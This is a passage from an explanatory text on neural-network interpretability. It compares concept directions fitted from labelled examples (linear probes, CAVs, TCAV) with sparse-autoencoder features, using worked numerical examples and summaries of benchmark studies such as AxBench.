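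Shilov and colleagues then tried every subset of the six neurons on 100 prompts and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 4.56 with none of the six in place, 0.68 with only the strongest, and 0.06 with all of them. Removing any one neuron from the full group, even the strongest, left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07 because the others compensated. A researcher who tested these neurons one at a time would therefore have concluded that none of them mattered.

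## The view that a feature is a projection onto a concept direction

On this view, a feature is a number that a researcher computes by projecting a layer's activation vector onto a concept direction. The researcher chooses the concept and fits the direction from labelled inputs. Unlike a neuron's axis, the direction can give weight to every neuron in the layer.

### The procedure

1. Choose a layer of the network and a position in it, such as the last token of a text.
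2. Collect inputs that show the concept and inputs that don't, run the network on all of them, and record the activation vector h(x) at that position for each input x.
3. Fit a vector w that separates the two groups, for example by subtracting the average vector of the non-examples from the average vector of the examples.
4. Divide w by its length to get the concept direction, u = w / ‖w‖.
5. For any new input x, compute the projection u · h(x).

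The feature is the function that maps x to u · h(x). Once the direction u is fixed, the only step left for each new input is to take the dot product of u and h(x).

The examples define the concept. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Konz, Godfrey and colleagues defined "snake" by the photographs in 17 snake classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used an equal number of randomly chosen photographs of other things as non-examples. They also fitted a direction for a concept with no everyday name, the transition between a finely patterned area and a smooth one, such as where fur meets a plain background. The snake set had 4,374 training images, and the transition set had only 362.

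A concept direction depends as much on the non-examples as on the examples. A direction that separates photographs of brown hair from random photographs may be close to the one for black hair, because both largely separate hair from everything else. If the non-examples are photographs of black hair, the direction has to reflect the difference in colour.

Researchers disagree about the best rule for fitting w. Besides the mean difference, a common choice is to train a linear classifier and use its weights as w. These weights form a vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, called its normal vector. Konz and colleagues note that the boundary alone doesn't determine the sign of w, because two opposite directions are at right angles to it. Researchers usually choose the direction that points towards the examples of the concept, so that a higher projection means greater similarity to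 them.

*Concept Boundary Vectors* states that the procedure assumes both that a flat boundary can separate the activation vectors of different concepts and that a single vector can capture most of a concept's meaning in the network. The procedure returns a direction even when neither assumption holds for a concept.

### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a researcher has three examples of a concept and three non-examples:

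| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projection onto u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 3 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Example | 1 | 3 | 2.83 |
| Example | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Non-example | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Non-example | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Non-example | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Neither neuron alone can separate the groups. The examples have the values 3, 1 and 2 on neuron 1, and the non-examples have 2, 0 and 1. A threshold of 1.5 misclassifies the example at 1 and the non-example at 2, so it gets four of six right. No other threshold does better, and neuron 2 has the same six values in a different order.

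The average of the examples is (2, 2) and the average of the non-examples is (1, 1), so the mean difference is (1, 1). Its length is √2, and dividing by the length gives u = (0.707, 0.707). The projection of (3, 1) is 3 × 0.707 + 1 × 0.707 = 2.83. All three examples have this projection, because the two activations in each add up to 4. All three non-examples have a projection of 1.41, because the two activations in each add up to 2. A threshold of 2.12, halfway between, classifies all six correctly.

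The projection succeeds because the variation within each group cancels out. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) differ by 2 on each neuron, but in opposite directions, so their sums are equal. Real activation vectors also vary along the concept direction, and the two groups usually overlap. A real test would also use held-out inputs.

### What the number means

A projection has the same units as the activations, and those units differ between networks. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activation vectors vary among texts with the same label. The variance, averaged over the coordinates of the vector, was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.1 and 63 to 84. A difference of 5 between two projections would therefore be very large for most directions in the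 Llama model but negligible for most in the Gemma model.

Researchers can remove the units by subtracting the average projection and dividing by the standard deviation. In the worked example, this gives +1 for every example of the concept and −1 for every non-example. The rescaled values depend on the inputs used to compute the average and standard deviation, so a mildly positive film review might score above average among hostile reviews and below average among enthusiastic ones.

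The zero point is arbitrary too. All six projections in the table are positive, including those of the non-examples. A projection of zero means the activation vector is at right angles to u, and the boundary between examples and non-examples need not fall there. If both neurons' values were 10 lower for every input, every projection would be negative, but the examples would still score 1.41 higher than the non-examples.

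Adding an offset to the projection can put zero between examples and non-examples, so that the sign tells them apart. *FastCAV* uses b = −u · m, where m is the average of all the activation vectors in the training data. Here m is (1.5, 1.5) and b is −2.12, so u · h(x) + b is 0.71 for every example and −0.71 for every non-example. Some researchers leave the offset out. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which studies concepts in transformers for images and text, scores each token by its dot product with a concept vector and treats a positive score as alignment with the concept. This is correct only if zero lies between the scores of the two groups.

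To turn the projection into a yes or no, a researcher picks a threshold using labelled data. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more examples, so the right choice depends on which mistake is worse. The AUROC measures performance without a threshold. It is the chance that a random example of the concept scores above a random non-example, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the worked example, the projection has an AUROC of 1. Neuron 1 gets 7 points over the nine pairs of an example and a non-example, so its AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

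The projection is not a probability, and it does not generally measure how much of the concept an input contains. The vector (6, 2) has a projection of 5.66, twice that of (3, 1), but an input with twice the projection need not be twice as striped or twice as positive, because the researcher fitted u using only yes-or-no labels. The researcher would have to test separately whether larger projections correspond to more of the concept.

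### Reading the last token or pooling over tokens

A text produces one activation vector per token, so the researcher must choose which to project. In most current language models, attention covers only the current token and earlier ones, so the last token's vector is the only one that can reflect the whole text. Sadeghi and Becker use it partly for this reason and partly because it separated their labels better than max pooling did, for both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models they tested.

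Mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens. Because projection is linear, projecting the average gives the same number as averaging the projections. Max pooling takes each neuron's highest value over all the tokens, so the result can combine values from different tokens into a vector that no single token had.

For example, suppose a text has two tokens with activation vectors (4, 1) and (0, 2). Their projections onto u are 3.54 and 1.41. Using only the last token gives 1.41. Mean pooling gives the vector (2, 1.5), whose projection is 2.47. Max pooling gives (4, 2), whose projection is 4.24, higher than that of either token. With a threshold of 2.12, the result is "no" for the last token and "yes" for mean and max pooling, so the researcher needs to fit the direction and the threshold with the same pooling method that they will use on new texts.

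Each choice can lose information. Mean pooling dilutes a concept that appears in only a few tokens. Max pooling preserves strong activations but is sensitive to outliers. Reading the last token works only if the network has carried the information to the end of the text.

Researchers can also keep each token's activation vector separate. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) fits each concept direction using 243 positive and 243 neutral texts, and takes the activation vector at every position where the model predicts a token of its answer. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* compares the scores of tokens that show a concept with those of tokens that don't. It takes the tokens that don't show the concept only from inputs without it, because attention can spread information about a dog, for example, to tokens that have nothing to do with dogs.

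### From linear probes to concept activation vectors

The linear classifiers behind this approach were first used to compare layers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio trained a separate classifier on each of many layers of an image network to predict each photograph's class. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error on held-out photographs was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

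A later layer can't contain more information about the photograph than the layers it was computed from, but Alain and Bengio explain that it presents the information in a form that is easier to use. They illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same picture written out as raw computer code. A person who saw the code instead of the picture wouldn't recognize the danger in time to run.

Each of their probes computes a score for each class, using that class's weight vector and offset, and converts the scores into probabilities. Each weight vector defines a direction, but Alain and Bengio were interested in the error at each layer and did not study the directions themselves.

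In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Been Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the activation vectors of example images of a concept from those of random images. They used the classifier's normal vector as the concept's direction and called it a concept activation vector, or CAV. The concept did not have to be one of the classes that the network was trained to recognise. For instance, a user could collect photographs of striped objects and get a direction for "striped" in a network trained only to name animals and objects.

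To check that the directions matched the concepts, Kim and colleagues took images they had not used for fitting and ranked them by cosine similarity instead of projection. When they ranked photographs of stripes with the vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, possibly because chief executives wear suits. The top three photographs of neckties, ranked with the vector for "model women", all showed women. The "CEO" result suggests that a direction captures whatever the example images have in common, which may include more than the researcher intended. Kim and colleagues suggest using these rankings to find biases in a set of examples.

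The classifiers' accuracy also indicates where in the network a concept is easy to read. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate at every layer, while those for objects and people improved in later layers. Konz and colleagues found the same improvement for snakes, but their classifiers for the transition between patterned and smooth areas were most accurate at intermediate layers.

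### The TCAV score

A projection records the state of one layer. To find out whether a class score depends on that state, Kim and colleagues measured how the score changes when the activation vector moves along the concept direction. For a class k, let s(a) be the score that the later layers compute from the activation vector a. The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for one image x, is the directional derivative

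S(x) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [s(h(x) + εu) − s(h(x))] / ε = ∇s(h(x)) · u

where ∇s, the gradient, lists how fast the score changes with each neuron. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of a class's images for which S(x) is positive.

As a toy case, suppose the later layers compute the zebra score as n₁² − 3n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the values of the two neurons, and take u = (0.707, 0.707) from the worked example. The gradient is (2n₁, −3). Three photographs of zebras with activation vectors (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) have sensitivities of 2.12, 0.71 and −0.71. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.67. All three photographs have the same projection, 2.83, so projections and sensitivities aren't interchangeable. The TCAV score ignores the size of the sensitivities, so 2.12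 counts the same as 0.71.

A classifier will return some direction even when its "examples" are random images, so Kim and colleagues fitted the vector repeatedly for each concept, typically 500 times, using a new batch of random images each time. They then used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5, and discarded the concept at that layer if it didn't. This removed, for instance, a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class at one layer. However, with 500 repetitions even a small effect can pass, so passing the test shows that the score is consistent but not whether the effect is large. For example, if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would be more than four standard errors from 0.5.

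In two image classifiers, the scores were high for "red" in fire engines and "striped" in zebras. They were also high for "female" in the class "apron", although neither network was trained on gender labels.

### The experiment with captions

These results are plausible, but nobody knows independently how much a real classifier relies on stripes. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case in which they could estimate the right answer. They collected images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. The noise level p was the probability that a random word replaced the correct caption. With p = 0, every cab image had the word "cab" at the bottom, so a network could learn to classify the images by reading the captions. With p = 0.3, the captions were less reliable.

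"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" describes an experiment with four networks, each trained on images with a different level of noise in their captions. The researchers then tested the networks on images without captions. A network that relied on the pictures should still do well, and one that relied on the captions should do badly. They compared the test results with the TCAV scores for the picture and caption concepts. To get a direction for the caption alone, they shuffled all the other pixels in the image.

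For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and each had a higher TCAV score for the picture than for the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. This is good evidence that the score can detect what a network relies on, although it comes from only four networks and concepts that are easy to tell apart.

Kim and colleagues also tested a rival method, the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the class score. They showed 50 people maps for two of the networks and asked how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. Participants identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment shows a weakness of saliency maps, but it doesn't establish that people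 understand TCAV scores better, because nobody did the same task with TCAV scores.

### Measuring what company reports discuss

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand used the approach in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) to measure how much companies write about environmental, social and governance matters. Investors want this information. Governance covers topics such as board structure and anti-corruption rules. For each of the three topics, the researchers had 2,000 sentences from company reports and news articles, which three experts had labelled as being about the topic or not. They put the sentences inside a prompt that asked about the topic and gave them to four language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

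They compared two ways of extracting the concept from the activations. In the first, a linear probe, a classifier on each layer produces a score, and a second classifier combines the scores of 31 to 59 layers, depending on the model. Before conversion to a probability, the combined score is a weighted sum of activations plus an offset, so it amounts to a single projection of all the layers' vectors joined end to end. The second method, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), trains a nonlinear predictor on the activation vectors and finds the directions to which the predictor is most sensitive. It scores a sentence by the cosine similarity of its activations to the strongest direction, or to the five strongest, averaged over layers.

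The table gives each approach's best accuracy, in percent. The model's own answer is its reply to a yes-or-no question about the sentence. The word-count classifier's only input is which words and pairs of words occur. The fine-tuned models are smaller language models that other researchers had retrained for this task.

| | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95.1 | 92.2 | 86.4 |
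| RFM directions | 94.0 | 86.8 | 84.6 |
| Model's own answer | 93.0 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Word-count classifier | 88.3 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Fine-tuned models | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.7 |

These figures come from partly different test sets. On the same 500 test sentences, the probe beat the model's own answer for every model and topic, by 6.1 percentage points on average. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that doesn't appear in the model's response. But the probe learned how the experts apply each concept from 1,000 labelled sentences, while the model was given only a short question or description. The word-count classifier, which also learned from labels, beat the best of the models' own answers on social and governance topics too. Some of the probe's lead is therefore probably due to the labels rather than to its access to the activations.

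Reading the last token gave the highest accuracy for environmental content, while max pooling was best for the other two topics. With the smaller Qwen model, for example, accuracy on social content was 92.2% with max pooling, 91.1% with mean pooling and 90.3% with the last token. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token did better than max pooling for truthfulness and sentiment, but these results show that this doesn't hold for every concept.

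Hazenoot and colleagues also tested whether the score tracks how much of a text is about the topic. They built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences about the topic, and calculated the rank correlation between the score and the number of such sentences. A rank correlation of 1 means that both put the paragraphs in the same order. The correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for the probe with mean pooling, 0.61 to 0.89 for the probe with whichever pooling had classified single sentences best, and 0.41 to 0.83 for the average of five RFM directions. Mean pooling suits this task because the average shifts with each additional sentence on the topic. The labels give only the number of relevant sentences, so the test can't show whether the score also reflects how strongly a single sentence concerns the topic.

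The RFM scores show why the zero point means little without an offset. For governance in the smaller Qwen model, the cosine similarities to the strongest direction averaged −0.046, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Nearly every sentence scored below zero, including those about governance, but the AUROC was still 0.86.

The scores also depend on the prompt around the sentence. Across seven prompt wordings for governance, the probe's accuracy varied by 3 to 5 points when it read the last token, and the accuracy of the RFM directions varied by 7 to 9 points. Someone who reuses a direction should therefore also reuse its prompt.

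### The case for the view

The main attraction of this view is that researchers can choose which concepts to study. Kim and colleagues studied a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy on a scale from 0 to 4. Doctors base the grade on signs such as small aneurysms and laser scars, and the researchers fitted a direction for each sign. They found that a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade raised the network's score for grade 1. The network also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. After seeing this, a doctor said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight for grade 1. She could interpret the finding at once because it concerned a sign she uses. Someone who starts from the neurons first has to work out what each one responds to.

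The method also needs few examples. Kim and colleagues used 30 photographs per concept to show that "arms" matter to the class "dumbbell", and *FastCAV* recommends at least 60. In the study of company reports, a probe trained on 100 labelled sentences matched or beat the model's own answers in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and topic, and a probe trained on 250 did so in 11.

Once the network has processed an input, reading a feature from a vector of 12,288 numbers takes 12,288 multiplications and about as many additions, far fewer than a single layer of the network requires. Fitting the direction can also be fast. For the image classifier Inception-v3, *FastCAV* reports a mean time of 0.4 seconds per direction using averages, compared with 44.7 seconds using the usual classifier. At those speeds, the 500 repetitions for a TCAV test take about three minutes instead of six hours.

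Finally, the definition also works in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, because a projection doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

Researchers can choose which concepts to test, but the method can't reveal one that nobody thought to test. In the dumbbell case, earlier researchers had already noticed arms in images generated to activate the network's dumbbell neuron.

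## The view that features should be found without labels

A researcher can fit a concept direction for anything that has examples and non-examples, whether or not the network uses it as a single variable in its computation. On a rival view, features are the variables the network computes with, so researchers should discover them instead of choosing them in advance. The Othello model supports this view. A researcher who had tried only the labels "black" and "white", and not "mine" and "yours", would have misjudged how the model represents the board.

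Proponents hope that an algorithm given only activation vectors could find features that no one has thought of yet. Most researchers who attempt this use a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that each activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, which superposition allows to be much longer than the number of neurons. The autoencoder learns this list, called a dictionary, by practising on a large number of activation vectors. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a version that processes an activation vector a as follows:

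1. The encoder takes the dot product of a with a learned vector eᵢ for each feature i, and adds a learned offset bᵢ.
2. A ReLU replaces negative results with zero, which gives the feature's value: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + bᵢ).
3. The decoder multiplies a second learned vector dᵢ by each value and adds everything up, with a constant vector c, to rebuild the activation vector: â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F, where F is the number of features.
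4. During training, an algorithm adjusts e, b, d and c to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the values of the active features and is weighted by the constant λ. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but Barez and colleagues explain that a count doesn't change when a value changes slightly, so it gives no useful gradient for training. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every value and doubling every decoder vector.

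In the earlier layer with two neurons, a dog adds (1, 0) to the activation vector, a car adds (0, 1) and a bathtub adds (1, 1). An autoencoder with features for only dogs and cars can rebuild the bathtub's vector exactly by activating both, at a penalty of (1 + 1)λ = 2λ. With a third feature whose decoder vector is (1, 1), the penalty falls to λ√2, or about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a separate feature for bathtubs, even without labels.

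The penalty also distorts the values. With λ = 0.2, the loss for a photograph of a dog is (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is smallest at f = 0.9 instead of the correct 1. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged, and top-k keeps only the k largest values.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors.

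### How it differs from a concept projection

Before the ReLU, each value fᵢ is the projection of the whole activation vector onto the direction of eᵢ, multiplied by the length of eᵢ and shifted by an offset. A linear classifier's score has the same form. But a researcher fits a concept direction to separate two labelled groups, while the training algorithm chooses all the autoencoder's directions together so that the autoencoder can reconstruct activation vectors from few active features.

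Autoencoder features also differ from projections because a ReLU sets their negative values to 0. In the toy layer, a suitable encoder vector for "dog" is (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 for a dog, 0 for a bathtub and −1 for a car. The projection ranks bathtubs above cars, but the ReLU gives both a value of 0. An autoencoder feature therefore does not distinguish between inputs on which it is inactive.

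Each feature also has two vectors, an encoder vector and a decoder vector, which can point in different directions. In this example, the encoder vector for "dog" is (1, −1), so that cars don't activate the feature, but the decoder vector is (1, 0), which is what a dog adds. The two are 45 degrees apart. Templeton and colleagues use "feature direction" to mean the decoder vector scaled to length 1.

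### Evidence that the network uses these features

The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Because there are millions of features, they usually have a language model write the descriptions. For one feature of the largest autoencoder, the strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also activated on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data was all text.

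To find out whether Claude 3 Sonnet used such features, Templeton and colleagues gave it the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how far the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the largest effects included one for Kobe Bryant and one for California, which doesn't appear in the sentence. The California feature is the kind of intermediate variable that the view predicts, and the researchers found it without supplying a label for "California". But this is a hand-picked example, and it doesn't show that most features play such a role.

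### Features split as the dictionary grows

The set of features found depends on the size of the dictionary, although there should be a definite set if features are the network's own variables. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest autoencoder, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. They call this feature splitting.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

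A more specific feature can also stop a general one from activating on some inputs it should cover. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with "s" that stays inactive on "short", because a separate feature for "short" includes part of the same direction. Researchers call this absorption, and they can detect it with a labelled probe for words starting with "s", which responds to the words the feature misses.

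The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the random starting point of its training. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders with the same design and data often share fewer than half their features, although frequent and clear-cut ones tend to recur. They recommend treating a dictionary as one approximate decomposition of the activations, since other dictionaries may reconstruct them equally well.

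### Red and blue eggs and cubes

There may be no single correct set of features to find. Suppose a network classifies pictures of red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes into those four kinds. In one layer, the first neuron's activation is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second neuron's is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. The obvious description is that the layer has two features, colour and shape, but one can also describe it as having four, one for each kind of object. Both descriptions account for everything the network does with these pictures.

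A sparse autoencoder with four features could describe the pictures by colour and shape or by kind of object. If its features are red, blue, cube and egg, two are active on every picture and the penalty is 2. If it has one feature for each kind of object, such as red cube, only one is active and the penalty is 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild the vectors exactly, so training favours the object features because their penalty is lower, even if a programmer had set the model's weights by hand to compute colour and shape.

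If the layer also records minor details, such as how furry or translucent an object is, and there are twenty training pictures, a large enough dictionary can give each picture its own feature and rebuild the picture's vector perfectly from that feature alone. Features in this sense range from memorised cases, through groups of cases the network handles alike, to the true primitives of its computation.

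Researchers have found definite computational primitives only in small networks trained on well-defined algorithms, and even there, finding them can be hard. One such network learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Researchers first showed that its MLP behaved as if it multiplied sines and cosines. The MLP turned out to do this by approximating an integral, although one guess after the first result was that it approximated squares.

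Descriptions at the other levels can still be useful. If a network behaves consistently within each of the four kinds of object, testing it takes four cases instead of one for every possible picture. For celebrities' birthdays, which follow no rule, memorised cases are probably the right description. But these descriptions may fail on new inputs. A list of four known objects doesn't help predict the network's response to a green cube, whereas someone who knows that the network computes shape separately can predict part of it.

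An analyst's categories may not match the network's. But an autoencoder's categories depend on the size of its dictionary, its sparsity penalty and its training text, so they may not match the network's either, which weakens the argument against labels.

### When the description is wrong

This method also uses labels, after training, when each feature is given a description. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined published autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features per layer and descriptions written by a language model. Some features worked well. One in layer 18, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita".

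Another feature, in layer 29, had the description "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". With this feature suppressed, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket". A feature supposedly about wine and coffee was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". One supposedly about climate change was active on over 96% of all tokens.

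Layer 18 had five coffee features with slightly different descriptions. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words to suit each description and measured how strongly all five features responded. The matching feature had the strongest response for only two of the five lists. These examples show that a plausible description needs checking, but we can't use them to estimate how common bad descriptions are, because they were selected.

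A concept direction can mislead in the same way, as when the direction for "CEO" picked out pinstripes. But the researcher who fitted that direction could check it against photographs labelled in advance. Researchers usually describe an autoencoder feature using the same activations that the description is meant to explain.

### AxBench

Two large studies from 2025 compared autoencoder features with directions fitted from labels. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used the language models Gemma-2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. It took 500 concepts per layer from the descriptions of published autoencoder features. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept, and the researchers paired them with texts that didn't. Each concept had 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. The test texts included hard cases, which used a related word in a sense that didn't fit the concept.

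The researchers tested detection and steering. Detection measures how well a method's score separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector to bring the concept into the model's answer. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The table gives averages over the four layers.

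| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders are not competitive at either task. For detection, though, the gap depends mostly on how the feature is chosen. Each concept was the description of a particular feature, and that feature scored only 0.695 on texts written to match the description. When they instead picked the feature that best separated the training texts, the score rose to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the mean difference's score. The dictionary usually contained a direction that detected the concept fairly well, but the description belonged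 to a different one. Wu and colleagues attribute the low score at least partly to the descriptions, which tend to concern particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

The detection task seems to have been fairly easy. A classifier that used only word counts, without the network, scored within 0.03 of the best method, probably because texts that a language model writes about a concept tend to use the same telltale words.

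### Probing with sparse autoencoders

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions where an autoencoder ought to help. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For most tests they used the activation vector of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B. Ordinary probes received this vector, while autoencoder probes received the values of the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the two classes. If those features match real concepts, a probe that uses them should need fewer examples to find the right one.

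Picking the best of many autoencoder probes by their test results would have overstated the method's performance. The researchers instead used separate validation data to choose the best of five ordinary kinds of classifier for each task, then measured its performance on the test data. They compared these results with those obtained when autoencoder probes were also available to choose from. With plenty of clean data, an autoencoder probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. The extra option also brought no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When up to half of the training labels were wrong, an autoencoder probe did no better than an ordinary one in a direct comparison.

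Autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. When used to detect the phrase "living room", one feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Other researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison can produce such an advantage. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. The share rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used each feature's highest value over all the tokens and the ordinary probes still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens.

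### Replies and follow-ups

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept these results but argue that they concern the wrong task. Both studies start with a known concept, whereas autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes readers click on a headline. Autoencoders trained on headlines have returned features including protests, economic inequality and "how to" questions. The researcher can test each feature against the number of clicks, but a probe can't produce such a list. Peng and colleagues also point out that a reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation vector, which puts autoencoder probes at a disadvantage.

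This is a good argument for using autoencoders but weaker support for the claim that their features are the network's variables. A list of candidate concepts can lead to a true discovery about headlines even if the network that produced the list uses different variables.

Others dispute the results on steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that choosing features by their effect on the model's output closes most of the gap to simple labelled methods. It also found that the inputs that activate a feature reveal little about how well it steers. This is consistent with AxBench, where choosing features by how well they detect a concept made steering slightly worse.

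Later work also uses labels. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering, and that features whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well. It suggests including the features that a concept has split into. *MAxBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, scores every feature by how well it separates labelled examples from non-examples, and notes that a single feature may not correspond cleanly to a concept. In both cases the dictionary comes from unlabelled data, but labelled data determines which features stand for the concept.

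Newer autoencoder designs are not clearly better at detecting concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement in the newer ones that was not statistically significant. *SAEBench* (2025), which tests autoencoders on several kinds of task, also reports that simpler methods do better on some of them. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods may be more reliable for concepts that a researcher can specify in advance.

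### What scores on an analyst's labels cannot show

AxBench and the probing study measure how well each method detects categories that people or language models chose. They can show which method does this best, but not which categories the network uses.

In the example of the eggs and cubes, suppose an autoencoder has learned one feature for each of the four kinds of object, and a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind tests it on "cube". Its best single feature, say "red cube", is active on half the cubes and on nothing else, so its AUROC is 0.75. An autoencoder with features for colour and shape would score 1 on "cube" but only 0.83 on "red cube". The mean difference scores 1 on both, whichever way the network computes its answer, because a researcher fits a new direction for each set of labels. Its higher score is therefore not evidence that "cube" or "red cube" is a variable in the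 network.

Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, using a well-known dataset of sentences labelled for grammaticality. The feature's AUROC was a modest 0.76, but many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were in fact ungrammatical. A vote among three language models contradicted the label for 25% of 1,000 sentences. On those contradicted sentences, the feature matched the vote more often than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels did. The two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, and the ordinary probe could also be used to find mislabelled ones. The result therefore doesn't show that autoencoders are better in general, but it does show that a low score can reflect errors in the labels.

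Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect list of the network's own features might give a probe only a slight advantage, so their negative result doesn't rule out that autoencoders find such features. They suggest testing autoencoders on networks trained on board games, because researchers know the true features there. But knowing a game's rules may not be enough to identify those features. In Othello, researchers first guessed that the network represented pieces as black or white, but it represented them as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

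## Which direction belongs to a concept

In AxBench, the mean difference and a linear probe computed from the same labelled texts detected concepts about equally well, but the mean difference steered much better. A concept direction therefore depends on the fitting rule as well as the labels, and the best rule depends on whether the researcher wants to detect the concept or change how strongly the network represents it.

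### Four rules for fitting a direction

Let μ₁ be the average activation vector of the examples and μ₀ that of the non-examples. The within-class covariance Σ is a matrix with one row and one column per neuron. Its entries show how much each neuron varies among inputs with the same label, and which neurons vary together. In the last two rules below, h is an input's activation vector, y is +1 for an example and −1 for a non-example, and b is an offset.

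| Rule | How to get w | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | w = μ₁ − μ₀ | Point from the average non-example to the average example |
| Discriminant direction | w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | Make the gap between the classes large relative to the spread within each class |
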